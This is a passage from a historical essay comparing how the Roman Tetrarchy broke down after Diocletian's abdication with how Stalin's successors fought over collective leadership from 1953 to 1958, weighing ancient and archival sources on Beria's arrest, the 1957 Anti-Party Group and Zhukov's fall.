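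Most of the detail comes from writers who took sides. Lactantius wrote *Of the Manner in Which the Persecutors Died* to show that God had punished the emperors who persecuted Christians. He had taught rhetoric at Nicomedia, Diocletian's capital in what is now north-western Turkey, and later tutored Constantine's eldest son. Bishop Eusebius of Caesarea wrote his *Life of Constantine* as a eulogy after the emperor died in 337. The Latin Panegyrics are speeches given in front of the emperors they praised. Omissi, in *Usurpation and the Construction of Legitimacy in Imperial Panegyric, 289-389*, considers them nearly worthless as evidence of what defeated rivals did, but very useful as evidence of what a court wanted people to believe.

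### Why Diocletian took colleagues

Diocletian commanded the bodyguard of the emperor Numerian. When Numerian was found dead in his litter in November 284, the officers chose Diocletian to replace him. Numerian's brother Carinus still held the west. In the spring of 285 he met Diocletian at the River Margus in modern Serbia with the stronger army, but one of his own men killed him. The brothers' father had come to power similarly three years earlier, when the previous emperor's troops mutinied and killed him. Diocletian could expect another army to try to kill and replace him too.

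Diocletian also had more frontiers than he could attend to. Barnes (1981), in *Constantine and Eusebius*, describes a peasant uprising in Gaul, raids from the sea and trouble on the Danube, while the Persian frontier needed watching. An emperor could lead only one army at a time, and if he sent a general who won a war at the other end of the empire, the soldiers might well proclaim that general emperor. In 285 Diocletian sent Maximian, an old friend from the army, to Gaul with the title of Caesar, or junior emperor. In April 286 he promoted Maximian to Augustus, the senior title, which he also held.

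Carausius's revolt soon showed the risk of leaving a commander without such a title. Maximian had given him a fleet to clear pirates from the Channel, and he kept some of the loot he recovered. Hearing that Maximian had ordered his death, he declared himself emperor in the autumn of 286 and took Britain and much of north-western Gaul. A storm wrecked the fleet that Maximian built against him. Carausius then began to present himself as a third emperor alongside Diocletian and Maximian, but they never accepted him.

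Diocletian fought in Germany in 288, on the Danube in 289 and in Syria in 290, then crossed the empire again to confer with Maximian in Milan. In 293 the two emperors appointed two Caesars, Constantius and Galerius. An orator who addressed Constantius a few years later said that the state had grown and needed more rulers, and he linked the appointments to the plan to recover Britain, which Constantius carried out in 296. The historian Byron Waldron thinks the emperors feared rebellious armies more than foreign enemies. Chen (2025), reviewing Waldron's *Dynastic Politics in the Age of Diocletian AD 284–311*, replies that the evidence points to both fears, and that no Roman soldier of that generation would have forgotten Persia's capture of the emperor Valerian in 260.

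*The triumph of dynasticism in the Roman imperial succession*, a thesis from the University of British Columbia, describes the policy as pre-empting potential usurpers by making them partners. This was risky because each partner had the army and title he would need to rebel. But a rebel would have faced three other emperors, and a Caesar who waited could expect to become Augustus anyway.

### Ranks, families and regions

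Each Augustus adopted a Caesar as his son. Maximian adopted Constantius, who had already married Maximian's daughter Theodora. Diocletian adopted Galerius, who married Diocletian's daughter Valeria, probably before he became Caesar. Galerius's daughter later married Maxentius, Maximian's son by birth.

Maxentius was a child in 293, but earlier emperors had promoted sons who were still children. Waldron (2023), in *Diocletian vs Heredity*, notes that Philip II became Caesar at five or six, and that since the late first century emperors had adopted heirs only when they had no son of their own. Passing over Maxentius was therefore new. Constantius also had a son, Constantine, by an earlier partner. Constantine was about twenty and went to live at Diocletian's court.

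Constantius took charge of Gaul and Britain and lived mostly at Trier. Maximian moved to northern Italy and also held Africa and Spain. Barnes places Galerius first in Syria, Palestine and Egypt, while Diocletian spent much of his time on the Danube. Each of the four had his own court, administrators and standing army, and laws carried all their names. Four courts certainly cost more than one, though Lactantius exaggerates when he complains that each ruler tried to keep a larger army than any sole emperor had, and that soon more people were drawing wages from the state than paying taxes.

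### Were they equals?

Diocletian and Maximian called each other brothers, and the German historian Frank Kolb took this to mean formal equality. Leadbetter (1998), in *«Patrimonium indivisum»?*, disagrees. Diocletian's name always came first, and he had more titles. He called himself Jovius, after Jupiter, the ruler of the gods, while Maximian became Herculius, after Hercules, who was known for his labours. An orator praising Maximian in 289 described him reporting his achievements to Diocletian, but never the reverse. The speech is better evidence than panegyric usually is, because the orator had every reason to make Maximian look like an equal but could not quite do so. Diocletian also went west to campaign and confer, while Maximian made no such visits to the east. Leadbetter calls this arrangement delegation rather than power-sharing.

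Diocletian sometimes made major decisions without his western colleagues. In 303 he and Galerius began persecuting Christians. According to New Advent's translation of Lactantius, they told Maximian and Constantius to enforce the edicts without having asked their opinion. Maximian obeyed readily. Constantius demolished some churches so that he would not seem to defy his superiors, but otherwise left Christians alone. Lactantius had reason to protect the reputation of Constantius, who was Constantine's father, so he may have understated Constantius's part in the persecution.

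In 301 Diocletian set maximum prices throughout the empire, with death as the penalty for charging more. Barnes counts fragments of the edict from more than forty eastern cities and none from the west, and concludes that Maximian and Constantius never published it. They may not have been defying Diocletian, since Barnes suspects that he mainly wanted to limit what his own officials paid for supplies. Still, a colleague with his own administration could evidently leave an order unenforced.

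Maximian's retirement is the clearest example of Diocletian overruling a colleague. Maximian had an army, a rich territory and a son who hoped to succeed him, and he did not want to retire. But he abdicated on the same day as Diocletian and accepted a successor from outside his circle. Ancient writers describe no open conflict between the two in nearly twenty years of joint rule. Leadbetter calls this "a civil war which stubbornly refused to happen", and thinks the arrangement worked because Maximian allowed it to. Maximian owed his position to Diocletian, and owed nothing comparable to anyone who came after Diocletian.

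The Tetrarchy before 305 therefore hardly qualifies as a collective leadership. Diocletian was at least a predominant leader in Gill's sense, and perhaps a dominant one. The long peace among the four is weak evidence that equals can share an empire. It shows that colleagues with separate armies may keep the peace when they all accept one man's decisions, but when he leaves, they need another man with the same authority. Diocletian's colleagues had accepted him because he had appointed them, directly or through Maximian, and he could not pass that basis for his authority on to Galerius.

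### Was there a plan?

Historians disagree about how much of the Tetrarchy Diocletian planned. Otto Seeck, writing in the 1890s, thought Maximian's ambition had forced the partnership on him. Kolb thought Diocletian had followed a master plan. William Seston, and later Leadbetter, argued that he responded to one emergency after another.

Leadbetter dates Maximian's appointment as Caesar to December 285, after Diocletian had announced the consuls for 286. The argument rests partly on the consulship, which a new Caesar could expect to hold soon after his appointment. Maximian first held it in 287. If Diocletian had chosen him straight after beating Carinus, as Barnes believes, there would have been time to name him consul for 286. On Leadbetter's dating, Maximian was Caesar for only about fourteen weeks, which does not suggest careful preparation. According to Chen, Waldron also finds signs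 of improvisation in 293, because he thinks that Galerius became Caesar some time after Constantius and that official records later gave both men the same date.

Leadbetter's later book, *Galerius and the will of Diocletian* (2009), goes further and argues that modern historians invented the idea of the Tetrarchy as a reform of the imperial office. The name is certainly modern, as *Corcoran, Empire of the Tetrarchs* (1997), a review of a study of the emperors' pronouncements, points out.

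There is better evidence that Diocletian had planned his retirement by 303. That November he celebrated twenty years in power, and officials added a year to the count of Maximian's shorter reign so that both could celebrate together. Lactantius also believed that Galerius meant to celebrate his own twentieth anniversary and then resign, as Diocletian had done. Galerius died about ten months before that anniversary, so we cannot know whether he would have resigned.

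Diocletian most likely improvised in 285 and 293 and later decided that both senior emperors should retire together and their Caesars succeed them. No surviving law specifies who should then become the new Caesars. *Diocletian vs Heredity* finds that Diocletian and Galerius consistently ignored hereditary claims, in 285, 293, 305, 308 and 311. But because this practice depended on whoever was making the appointment, a disappointed candidate had no procedure to appeal to, and his colleagues had no agreed way to prove him wrong.

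### The abdication

Diocletian fell seriously ill in 304, and for a time people at Nicomedia thought he was dead. On 1 May 305 he abdicated there, and Maximian abdicated at Milan. Constantius and Galerius became Augusti. The new Caesars were Severus, an officer and friend of Galerius, and Maximin Daia, Galerius's nephew.

In Lactantius's version, Galerius bullied a weeping Diocletian into resigning by threatening civil war. Diocletian assumed Maxentius and Constantine would be the new Caesars. Galerius refused, saying he wanted men who would fear him and do nothing without his orders. At the ceremony, the soldiers were all looking at Constantine when Galerius pushed him aside and pulled Daia forward.

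The private conversation is surely invented. Lactantius could have learned from people at Nicomedia that the crowd expected Constantine, but he could not have known what the emperors said to each other in private. He also makes Galerius complain of fifteen years stuck on the Danube, when Galerius had been Caesar for only twelve and had started out in the east. Waldron rejects the whole story of coercion and thinks the succession was Diocletian's own decision. One of his reasons, Chen notes, is that Lactantius describes Diocletian as intermittently insane after his illness, yet Galerius called on him for help three years later. Barnes trusts Lactantius more, because coins, inscriptions and papyri confirm many of his details, and because Lactantius wrote as a subject of Licinius, a later eastern emperor, and so had no need to repeat Constantine's propaganda.

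The disagreement over why Diocletian abdicated affects how the Tetrarchy should be classified. If Galerius forced him out, the senior emperor's colleagues could remove him, and he had never had one-person rule. If he left by choice, nobody had tested whether they could remove him.

Both new Caesars were Galerius's men, whoever chose them. Constantius ranked first among the four rulers but had no ally among them. According to Lactantius, Galerius reckoned that the other three could easily make Constantius abdicate. Constantine stayed at Galerius's court, and Omissi and Waldron both regard him as a hostage for the good behaviour of his father, Constantius. Maxentius lived near Rome as a private citizen. Constantine and Maxentius had the most obvious grievances, and both were adults whom the soldiers knew well.

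### York and Rome

Constantius died at York on 25 July 306, and his army proclaimed his son Constantine Augustus. According to Lactantius, Constantine had escaped from Galerius at night, taking the government's post-horses to prevent pursuit, and reached his father just before he died. Eusebius also says Constantine escaped, and compares him to Moses.

Barnes thinks Constantine and others made up the dramatic journey. In his reconstruction, Constantine joined his father in Gaul in 305, campaigned with him in Britain and was the expected heir. Omissi regards Constantine's proclamation as a plain usurpation. The main early evidence for Barnes's account, a speech of 310, is inconsistent, since the orator has Constantine reach his father both as the fleet leaves Gaul and at the deathbed. The orator also never says outright that Constantius named his son as successor, though nothing would have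 helped Constantine more. He says instead that a council of the gods chose Constantine. Omissi also asks why Galerius, if he had approved the appointment in advance, then reduced Constantine's rank.

When Constantine's portrait arrived, Galerius thought of burning it. His advisers warned him that the soldiers disliked the new Caesars and might desert to Constantine. He gave way, but made Severus the new Augustus and recognised Constantine only as Caesar. The tetrarchy again had two Augusti and two Caesars. Constantine accepted the lower rank for the time being.

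That October the remaining soldiers of the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's troops in Rome, proclaimed Maxentius emperor. Galerius had cut the Guard's numbers and planned to tax the city, which had long been exempt. He had made room for one emperor's son, Constantine, by promoting Severus, but he had no vacancy for Maxentius, his son-in-law, whom he also disliked. He sent Severus to Rome with an army that had once served Maximian. Maxentius sent a purple imperial robe to his father, Maximian, who came out of retirement. Severus's men deserted, and he surrendered at Ravenna and later died in captivity. Galerius then invaded Italy himself but retreated after some of his legions defected too.

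Maximian went to Gaul, where he gave Constantine the title of Augustus and married his own daughter Fausta to him. The orator at the wedding in 307 presented the title and the marriage as a family matter and hardly mentioned the other emperors. In 308 Maximian quarrelled with his son Maxentius and tore the purple robe from his shoulders at a public meeting. The soldiers protected Maxentius and drove Maximian out of Rome.

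### The meeting at Carnuntum

In November 308 Galerius brought Diocletian and Maximian together at Carnuntum, a fortress on the Danube east of modern Vienna. Maximian had to retire again. Licinius, an old army friend of Galerius, took Severus's place as Augustus without first serving as Caesar. Constantine was to be a Caesar again, and Maxentius received no title. In a later Latin history, Maximian and Galerius ask Diocletian to return to power, and he replies that they would never suggest it if they could see the vegetables he had planted at Salona, on the Adriatic coast.

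Lactantius counts six men ruling at once after Licinius's promotion. Daia, who had been a Caesar for more than three years, was furious that Licinius had been promoted above him. Galerius begged Daia to respect Licinius's grey hair. When that failed, Galerius abolished the title of Caesar and called Daia and Constantine "sons of the Augusti". Daia wrote back that his army had already hailed him as Augustus, and Galerius let all four use the title. Diocletian had been able to make Maximian abdicate, but five years later Galerius could not make Daia, his own nephew, accept third place.

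| Date | Augusti in the recognised group | Caesars in the recognised group | Claimants outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 286 | Diocletian, Maximian | None | Carausius |
| March 293 | Diocletian, Maximian | Constantius, Galerius | Carausius |
| May 305 | Constantius, Galerius | Severus, Maximin Daia | None |
| End of 306 | Galerius, Severus | Maximin Daia, Constantine | Maxentius, Maximian |
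| End of 307 | Galerius | Maximin Daia | Constantine, Maxentius, Maximian |
| End of 308 | Galerius, Licinius | Maximin Daia, Constantine | Maxentius; Domitius Alexander in Africa |
| End of 310 | Galerius, Licinius, Maximin Daia, Constantine | None | Maxentius |
| End of 311 | Licinius, Maximin Daia, Constantine | None | Maxentius |
| End of 312 | Constantine, Licinius, Maximin Daia | None | None |
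| End of 313 | Constantine, Licinius | None | None |
| End of 324 | Constantine | Three of his sons | None |

### The eliminations

Maximian took refuge with Constantine, then tried to seize his army and treasury in 310 while Constantine was fighting the Franks. Constantine caught him at Marseille, and Maximian soon died, officially by suicide. Galerius died of disease the following spring. Daia and Licinius hurried to claim Galerius's territory and faced each other across the straits near Byzantium, but agreed to divide it.

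In 312 Constantine invaded Italy, and Maxentius drowned in the Tiber during the Battle of the Milvian Bridge outside Rome. Omissi points out that the other emperors had promised Italy to Licinius. Constantine's orators had to present the war as a rescue, so they portrayed Maxentius as a tyrant, and one of them claimed in 313 that he was not Maximian's son.

Licinius did not object. He met Constantine in Milan early in 313 and married his half-sister Constantia. Meanwhile, Daia crossed into Europe to attack Licinius, who defeated him in Thrace that April. Daia died while fleeing a few months later. Licinius then had the surviving sons of Galerius, Severus and Daia killed.

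Constantine and Licinius were now the only two left. Barnes dates their first war to 316 and 317. Licinius lost most of his European provinces, and the two made peace and named three of their sons as Caesars. In 321 an orator celebrated the anniversary of that promotion but left out the praise of Licinius that earlier protocol would have required. Omissi reads the speech as preparation for another war. Constantine won that war in 324. He spared Licinius after Constantia pleaded for him, but had him executed the next year.

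### Explaining the breakdown

*The triumph of dynasticism* blames Diocletian's denial of hereditary right, and the events of 306 support this. Armies and guards in two distant cities chose emperors' sons within about three months of each other. Constantine must have thought ancestry mattered, because he later falsely claimed descent from Claudius II, a popular emperor of the 260s. Licinius presumably thought so too when he killed other rulers' children. *Dynasty and Collegiality*, a thesis on how emperors presented their legitimacy, adds that the Tetrarchs' own adoptions and marriages created family ties among them. Rivals could use these ties against one another, as Maximian did when he married Fausta to Constantine.

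But soldiers did not follow family alone. Daia held the east for eight years and Licinius ruled for sixteen, and neither was an emperor's son. In Rome the troops preferred Maxentius to Maximian, though many of them had served under the older man. The tax on Rome and the cuts to the Guard gave Maxentius's supporters practical reasons to rebel. Hereditary loyalty probably mattered most when soldiers already stood to lose something under the official candidate and needed someone else to support.

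Personal ambition is a weaker explanation. It helps explain who fought, since Maximian tried to regain power three times and Constantine took every opportunity he had. But it does not explain why the fighting began after 305, because Maximian had presumably been just as ambitious in the 290s, when he caused Diocletian no trouble.

In 305 the senior emperor retired and all four posts got new holders on the same day. Because Diocletian and Maximian retired together, Maximian could not outlast Diocletian and become the dominant emperor. Their joint retirement also meant that Severus and Daia had no time to win their soldiers' respect before the first crisis, and that no experienced Augustus remained to support them. Constantius died less than fifteen months later. Because the posts were ranked, one death required two decisions, who should move up and who should come in at the bottom. Galerius's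 decisions in 306 demoted Constantine, and his decision in 308 insulted both Caesars. Unlike the triumvirs, the Tetrarchs replaced lost partners, but they fought over the appointments.

These disputes probably became wars mainly because Diocletian was no longer in power to arbitrate them. He had excluded Maxentius in 293 without trouble, when Maxentius was a child and his father was still in power, and Constantine remained quiet as long as Diocletian ruled. Carnuntum complicates this explanation, since Diocletian was there and the settlement still failed. By then, however, he had no army and refused to take one back. He could recommend a settlement, but Galerius would have had to enforce it, and Galerius's soldiers had nearly deserted him outside Rome the year before.

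## The Soviet leadership from Stalin's death to 1958

Stalin's death on 5 March 1953 left his colleagues in much the same position as Diocletian's colleagues after his abdication. Stalin had appointed all of them and settled their quarrels, and none of them had enough authority to do the same for the others. Ten men agreed to lead the Soviet Union together. By the end of the year they had had one of them, Lavrenty Beria, executed. In June 1957 seven of the remaining nine tried to remove an eighth, Nikita Khrushchev, as head of the party. He defeated them, and nine months later he became head of the government too.

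The leaders' memoirs give conflicting accounts of who plotted and who hesitated. The transcripts of the party meetings at which they accused one another, which Russian archives began releasing in the 1990s, are better evidence but still need to be read with care. The historian Mark Kramer explains in a guide to the transcripts for the Cold War International History Project that speakers could edit their own remarks, and that senior officials then revised the whole text, sometimes over several months.

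### Party, government and police

The party's top committee, the Presidium, made the important decisions. Full members voted, while candidate members could only attend and speak. In principle the Presidium answered to the Central Committee, a body of well over a hundred regional party chiefs, ministers and generals, which could elect or dismiss the leaders at a full meeting, or plenum. But Kramer counts only six plenums in the last twelve years of Stalin's life, lasting ten days altogether. Khrushchev called them more often, though in all but one case the leaders had settled the result beforehand.

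The Secretariat managed the party's permanent staff and the appointment of officials throughout the country. The Council of Ministers, whose chairman was the premier, ran the government and the economy. In March 1953 the new leaders merged two police ministries into the Ministry of Internal Affairs, which ran the political police, had its own troops and guarded the leaders.

The older men had seen an alliance of equals end in one man's rule. When Lenin fell ill in 1922, Stalin joined Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev to stop Leon Trotsky, who headed the army, from succeeding him. Trotsky lost his army post in January 1925. The three allies then fell out, and Stalin used new partners, led by Nikolai Bukharin, to defeat Zinoviev and Kamenev, who turned to Trotsky for help too late. By the end of 1929 Stalin had also beaten Bukharin. *Personal dominance and the collective principle* (Gill 1982)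 notes that the public cult of Stalin began three weeks after Bukharin's group recanted. Stalin had Zinoviev and Kamenev shot in 1936 and Bukharin in 1938. Molotov, Voroshilov, Kaganovich and Mikoyan had backed Stalin in these struggles, so they knew what could happen to a former ally.

### Sharing out Stalin's posts

Stalin had been preparing to replace them as well. In October 1952 he attacked Molotov and Mikoyan in front of the Central Committee, enlarged the top committee to twenty-five and left both men out of its inner bureau. According to Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion* (2022), a study of the power struggles after Stalin and Mao, historians agree that he meant to destroy the older leaders. On 5 March 1953, while he was dying, his colleagues brought the two men back, cut the committee to its former size and divided the main posts. Party rules required a congress to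 approve such changes, but the leaders did not call one.

The first two columns follow the official order of rank, and the dates in the last column come mainly from Archontology's *Presidium of the Central Committee*.

| Member | Main post in March 1953 | Lost full membership |
|---|---|---|
| Georgy Malenkov | Premier | June 1957 |
| Lavrenty Beria | Minister of internal affairs | July 1953 |
| Vyacheslav Molotov | Foreign minister | June 1957 |
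| Kliment Voroshilov | Head of state, a largely ceremonial post | July 1960 |
| Nikita Khrushchev | Central Committee secretary | October 1964 |
| Nikolai Bulganin | Defence minister | September 1958 |
| Lazar Kaganovich | First deputy premier | June 1957 |
| Anastas Mikoyan | Trade minister | After 1964 |
| Maksim Saburov | Minister of machine building | June 1957 |
| Mikhail Pervukhin | Minister of power stations | June 1957 |

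For nine days Malenkov was both premier and a secretary of the Central Committee, the two posts that mattered most. On 14 March he gave up the Secretariat, officially at his own request. His colleagues had good reason to want this, because Stalin had held both posts. Malenkov remained premier and kept first place in the rankings, so he cannot have looked defeated.

When Malenkov left the Secretariat, Khrushchev became its only full member of the Presidium. He received the title of first secretary in September 1953. Few people saw him as a threat. A Russian historian quoted by Torigian thinks Khrushchev had the worst formal position of any contender that year. Stalin's colleagues had also underrated the same office when he took it in 1922.

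### The arrest of Beria

Beria, who ran the political police and supervised the atomic bomb programme, had the most dangerous post. He seems to have wanted his colleagues' goodwill. The day after the funeral he freed Molotov's wife, whom Stalin had imprisoned. In May he cleared the name of Kaganovich's brother, who had killed himself after an accusation of conspiracy. Khrushchev told the Central Committee that if he let a day go by without telephoning, Beria would ring to ask why.

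Beria quickly began to undo Stalin's terror. He reopened the case against a group of doctors accused of plotting to murder Soviet leaders and banned torture. He also wanted more local people in senior posts in the non-Russian republics. Many accounts claim the other leaders turned on him because he wanted to abandon socialism in East Germany. Torigian disputes this, drawing on recent archival work by Kramer and Aleksei Filitov. Beria and Molotov held similar views on Germany, and the Presidium endorsed most of Beria's proposals at home. In June Khrushchev himself wrote a memorandum on Latvia that closely resembled Beria's on Lithuania and Ukraine.

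Beria's colleagues were more worried about where he got his information. His memorandum on Lithuania reported that the authorities had arrested, killed or exiled 270,000 people there between 1944 and 1952, a tenth of the population, without defeating the nationalist underground. He had used police files to judge the work of party officials, and he could do the same to the men on the Presidium, including Khrushchev, who had run Ukraine during mass repressions. Beria had also arrested a police investigator who could incriminate Malenkov and Khrushchev, and he was proposing to arrest a former security minister, Malenkov's protégé.

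Malenkov and Khrushchev stopped talking at Malenkov's home because they thought Beria was listening. Four years later, they admitted that no one had been listening. Torigian also finds no reliable evidence that Beria was planning a coup. Like the weaker partner in the earlier example of the commitment problem, the other leaders attacked Beria because of what he would be able to do if they waited.

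Khrushchev, Malenkov, Bulganin and Molotov led the conspiracy against Beria. In Khrushchev's memoirs, Kaganovich asks who else is involved and joins once he hears that there is a majority, though Kaganovich later denied asking. Voroshilov greeted Khrushchev by loudly praising Beria, so Khrushchev left without mentioning the plan. Mikoyan thought Beria could still be useful, but was disturbed to hear that Beria had threatened to dismiss Bulganin as defence minister. Malenkov's former assistant claimed instead that Khrushchev and Bulganin had been on Beria's side until Malenkov frightened them into changing. Nobody else supports this account, and the assistant had an obvious interest in making Malenkov the hero.

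Because Beria's ministry guarded the Kremlin, the plotters needed soldiers. One marshal refused to help, but Georgy Zhukov, the most famous Soviet commander of the Second World War, gladly agreed because he believed Beria had once tried to have him arrested. General Kirill Moskalenko also agreed. The commander of the Moscow military district supported Beria, so the plotters sent him to exercises in another city and gave Moskalenko his job.

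On 26 June 1953 officers arrested Beria at a meeting of the Presidium. They waited in the next room until Malenkov pressed a hidden button. When they came in, several members jumped to their feet, and Zhukov told them to relax and sit down. Those members may not have known about the planned arrest, because in his draft speech for the meeting Malenkov suggested only moving Beria to the oil industry. Tank divisions took up positions in Moscow. Around midnight, thirty armed officers replaced the building's guards, and Moskalenko's men drove Beria to a garrison and later to an underground bunker.

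A plenum expelled Beria in July without hearing him, although party rules allowed any member to be present when others discussed his conduct. He wrote from the bunker to ask for an inquiry under Molotov or Voroshilov. Instead, the Presidium replaced the chief prosecutor with a more obedient one and set up a special court of eight, only two of whom worked in the justice system. Moskalenko, who had arrested Beria, was one of the judges. The court sentenced Beria and six associates to death, and all seven were dead by the end of 23 December. The historian Vladimir Naumov, whom Torigian quotes, thinks the leaders hurried because a proper investigation would have exposed their own crimes.

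They then cut the ministry's staff and, in 1954, moved the political police to a new body, the KGB, under closer party supervision. The KGB's first head, Ivan Serov, had worked with Khrushchev in Ukraine.

### Malenkov's second defeat

Malenkov did not behave like a future dictator. He complained when the party newspaper *Pravda* gave his speech at Stalin's funeral more space than Beria's and Molotov's, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled that he never interrupted people in meetings. In August 1953 he promised more food and consumer goods and lower farm taxes. Peasants began to call an overfull glass of moonshine a *malenkovsky*. His colleagues held this against him, and at a Presidium meeting in January 1955 Saburov accused him of giving in to "parliamentary popularity".

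Siegelbaum, in *The Anti-Party Group*, attributes Khrushchev's victory over Malenkov partly to policy. Khrushchev championed heavy industry and military spending, which pleased powerful groups in the party. He had also placed loyal men in its central and regional offices. Torigian thinks their policy disagreements were limited, and cites the Russian historian Elena Zubkova, who considers the conflict mainly a personal rivalry that Khrushchev started. The two accounts are compatible if Khrushchev exaggerated small differences to win support, as he later did with Molotov.

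Khrushchev also used Malenkov's old friendship with Beria against him. Kaganovich complained to the plenum of January 1955 that Malenkov and Beria had kept to themselves upstairs at the country house where Stalin lay dying, and had told the older leaders nothing. Molotov helped Khrushchev too. Malenkov therefore faced a broad majority and had no police force or party machine of his own, so his opponents did not need soldiers to remove him.

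Malenkov resigned as premier in February 1955, but he stayed on the Presidium and became minister of power stations. Bulganin succeeded him, and Zhukov took over the defence ministry. Molotov had wanted Khrushchev to become premier, so he evidently did not yet regard Khrushchev as dangerous. Much later, Molotov said that Khrushchev had tricked him into helping to bring Malenkov down. CIA analysts judged in *From the July Plenum (1955) to the 20th Party Congress* that Khrushchev was now "number one" but still lacked the Presidium's full support.

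### Seven votes against four

Khrushchev attacked Molotov next. At a plenum in July 1955 he turned a disagreement over how to repair relations with Yugoslavia into a condemnation of Molotov's whole approach. The plenum also promoted Alexei Kirichenko, who ran the party in Ukraine, and Mikhail Suslov, a Central Committee secretary, to full membership of the Presidium. In early 1956 Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes in a secret speech to a party congress, which made Stalin's oldest associates vulnerable. That year he also removed Molotov as foreign minister. In spring 1957 he abolished most of the industrial ministries in Moscow and transferred their factories to regional councils.

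On 19 May 1957 Khrushchev told a gathering of writers and other intellectuals, many of whom were not party members, that he and Molotov disagreed. Even Mikoyan, who usually supported him, thought he was wrong to do so. By then Malenkov, Molotov and Kaganovich had found four allies in Bulganin, Voroshilov, Saburov and Pervukhin. They wanted to remove Khrushchev as first secretary and put the KGB under the whole Presidium, since its head, Serov, reported to Khrushchev first. Seven of the nine remaining members of the 1953 leadership had now turned against Khrushchev. He could count on Mikoyan, Suslov and Kirichenko, the last two of whom had gained their votes through the promotions of 1955.

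*‘She Saved Him’* (Brown, 2025) uses the unedited transcript to reconstruct the first day. On the morning of Tuesday 18 June the plotters met as the inner committee of the Council of Ministers, to which Khrushchev did not belong. Over lunch they pressed him to call a Presidium meeting that afternoon, ostensibly to discuss speeches for Leningrad's anniversary. Suslov and Kirichenko were away, and Bulganin had let Zhukov, a candidate member, leave for army exercises 65 kilometres from Moscow. These absences gave the plotters six votes to two.

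Just before a press conference at three o'clock, Mikoyan whispered his suspicions to Ekaterina Furtseva, who headed the Moscow party and was the only woman in the leadership. Leonid Brezhnev, another candidate member, originally testified that when he asked her what to do, she said they must get Zhukov. In the printed version, which he helped edit, they make the decision together. Brown concludes that Furtseva set off the rescue, and Brezhnev's original testimony supports this. Accounts differ on which of them made which telephone calls. Zhukov drove back at 120 kilometres an hour and arrived late, but the meeting had to stop for evening engagements before the majority could finish its work.

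The full Presidium argued for three more days, now with seven members against Khrushchev and four for him. Zhukov was not a devoted supporter of Khrushchev, but he opposed dismissing him. He told the later plenum that he had suggested replacing the post of first secretary with a weaker one. According to the memoirs of Dmitry Shepilov, a candidate member who sided with the majority, Zhukov also sent Bulganin a note proposing a stern reprimand. Zhukov announced that the army would not support a dismissal, and threatened to tell the Central Committee what Molotov, Kaganovich, Voroshilov and Malenkov had done under Stalin.

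Military aircraft were bringing Central Committee members to Moscow. On the Friday about twenty of them, including Serov and Marshal Ivan Konev, got into the meeting and demanded a plenum. Saburov said the majority was facing officers today and would face tanks tomorrow, and the majority gave in. The Central Committee had never before overruled most of the Presidium, and Khrushchev was unsure it could. Serov wrote in his memoirs that when he and Zhukov vowed to give up their posts only if a plenum ordered it, Khrushchev answered that the Presidium had the right to remove them.

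At the plenum, Zhukov accused Molotov and Kaganovich of approving the execution of 38,679 people and said that Malenkov's safe had held 58 volumes of secretly recorded conversations among Soviet marshals. The audience shouted "Butchers!" Kaganovich asked Khrushchev whether he hadn't signed death warrants himself in Ukraine. Kaganovich had a point, but Khrushchev controlled the KGB, the interior ministry and the prosecutors. One former police officer claimed that Serov had destroyed the documents that incriminated Khrushchev.

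On 29 June the Central Committee expelled Malenkov, Molotov, Kaganovich and Shepilov from the Committee and from the leadership. Saburov lost his Presidium seat and Pervukhin dropped to candidate member. Bulganin and Voroshilov kept their seats for the time being, which helped conceal that Khrushchev had been in a minority. He called his opponents the Anti-Party Group, although, as the encyclopedia article *Anti-Party Group* points out, they did not oppose the party and were not really a group. Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia, Malenkov ran a power station in Kazakhstan, and Kaganovich managed a factory in the Urals.

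### Zhukov and Bulganin

Zhukov became a full member of the Presidium that June. In early October he left on an official visit to Yugoslavia. While he was away his colleagues prepared a case that he had weakened the party's control over the army, and on 26 October they dismissed him as defence minister. Three days later he lost his seats on the Presidium and the Central Committee.

The whole Presidium opposed Zhukov, and most of its members owed their promotion to Khrushchev. Nikolai Ignatov, one of those newly promoted, told the October plenum that Zhukov had wanted to punish Khrushchev in June. Konev, who had helped Zhukov force the June plenum, also denounced him publicly. Zhukov's fame did not help him, because no other commander would act for him against a united leadership. He retired. *The Fall of Zhukov*, an article from that year, reports that he kept his seat in the Supreme Soviet,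 the national legislature.

Bulganin was still premier, but after voting with the losing side he had no one to protect him. On 27 March 1958 Khrushchev replaced him while remaining first secretary. Bulganin became head of the State Bank, then lost his place on the Presidium that September. Khrushchev kept both of the posts that Malenkov had held for nine days in 1953 before his colleagues made him give one up.

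### Why the losers survived

After Beria, no defeated member of the Presidium was shot or imprisoned. Khrushchev told a party congress in 1961 that Kaganovich had telephoned him after the June plenum and begged not to be treated as Stalin would have treated him. Only Khrushchev reported the call, but the fear is believable, since both men had taken part in Stalin's purges.

Beria had been unusually dangerous to leave alive because he knew a great deal about the other leaders and had armed men who might have tried to free him. The rivals Khrushchev defeated in 1957 no longer controlled the political police, and his side had the files. Molotov could do little harm as ambassador to Mongolia.

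Executing the losers would also have been politically awkward for Khrushchev. His supporters had defeated the majority by blaming it for Stalin's killings, and Brezhnev had warned the plenum that the plotters would bring back the old methods against party officials if they won. Central Committee members had supported Khrushchev partly to be safe from those methods, and killing the losers would have shown them that they were not. A milder penalty also let Pervukhin, Bulganin and Voroshilov accept defeat and keep some position, whereas men expecting execution would have had a strong reason to keep fighting.

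### Appointments, force and norms

CIA analysts at the time attributed Khrushchev's victory in 1957 to his control of appointments. Their paper *The Khrushchev Purge* described a "Khrushchev-packed Central Committee" and a regional party organisation that liked him and benefited from his industrial reform. The American historian Robert Daniels called the mechanism a circular flow of power. The party's leader chooses regional officials, who control the selection of delegates to the party congress. The delegates elect the Central Committee, which elects the leader. Between March 1953 and February 1956, Khrushchev replaced forty-five of the eighty-four regional and republican first secretaries who answered directly to the Central Committee. Molotov later said that Khrushchev had managed to build his own Central Committee.

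Torigian considers this too simple. Many Central Committee members were ministers and officials in Moscow, and some did not want to move to the provinces under Khrushchev's reform. Serov noticed that several members waited to see who was winning before signing the demand for a plenum. Mikoyan wrote that if the Presidium had presented Khrushchev's removal as already decided, the Central Committee would undoubtedly have approved it. His judgment is strong evidence because he had worked with these people for decades and was on the winning side. Khrushchev's appointees could save him only if someone first brought them together for a plenum.

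Torigian argues that the party's rules were too vague and weak to decide who should win, so leaders relied on their reputations, on damaging information about rivals, and on the army and police. This is the best account of Beria's fall, because appointments hardly mattered and the plotters broke several rules to arrest him. It also explains why both sides competed so hard for the support of Zhukov and Serov in 1957.

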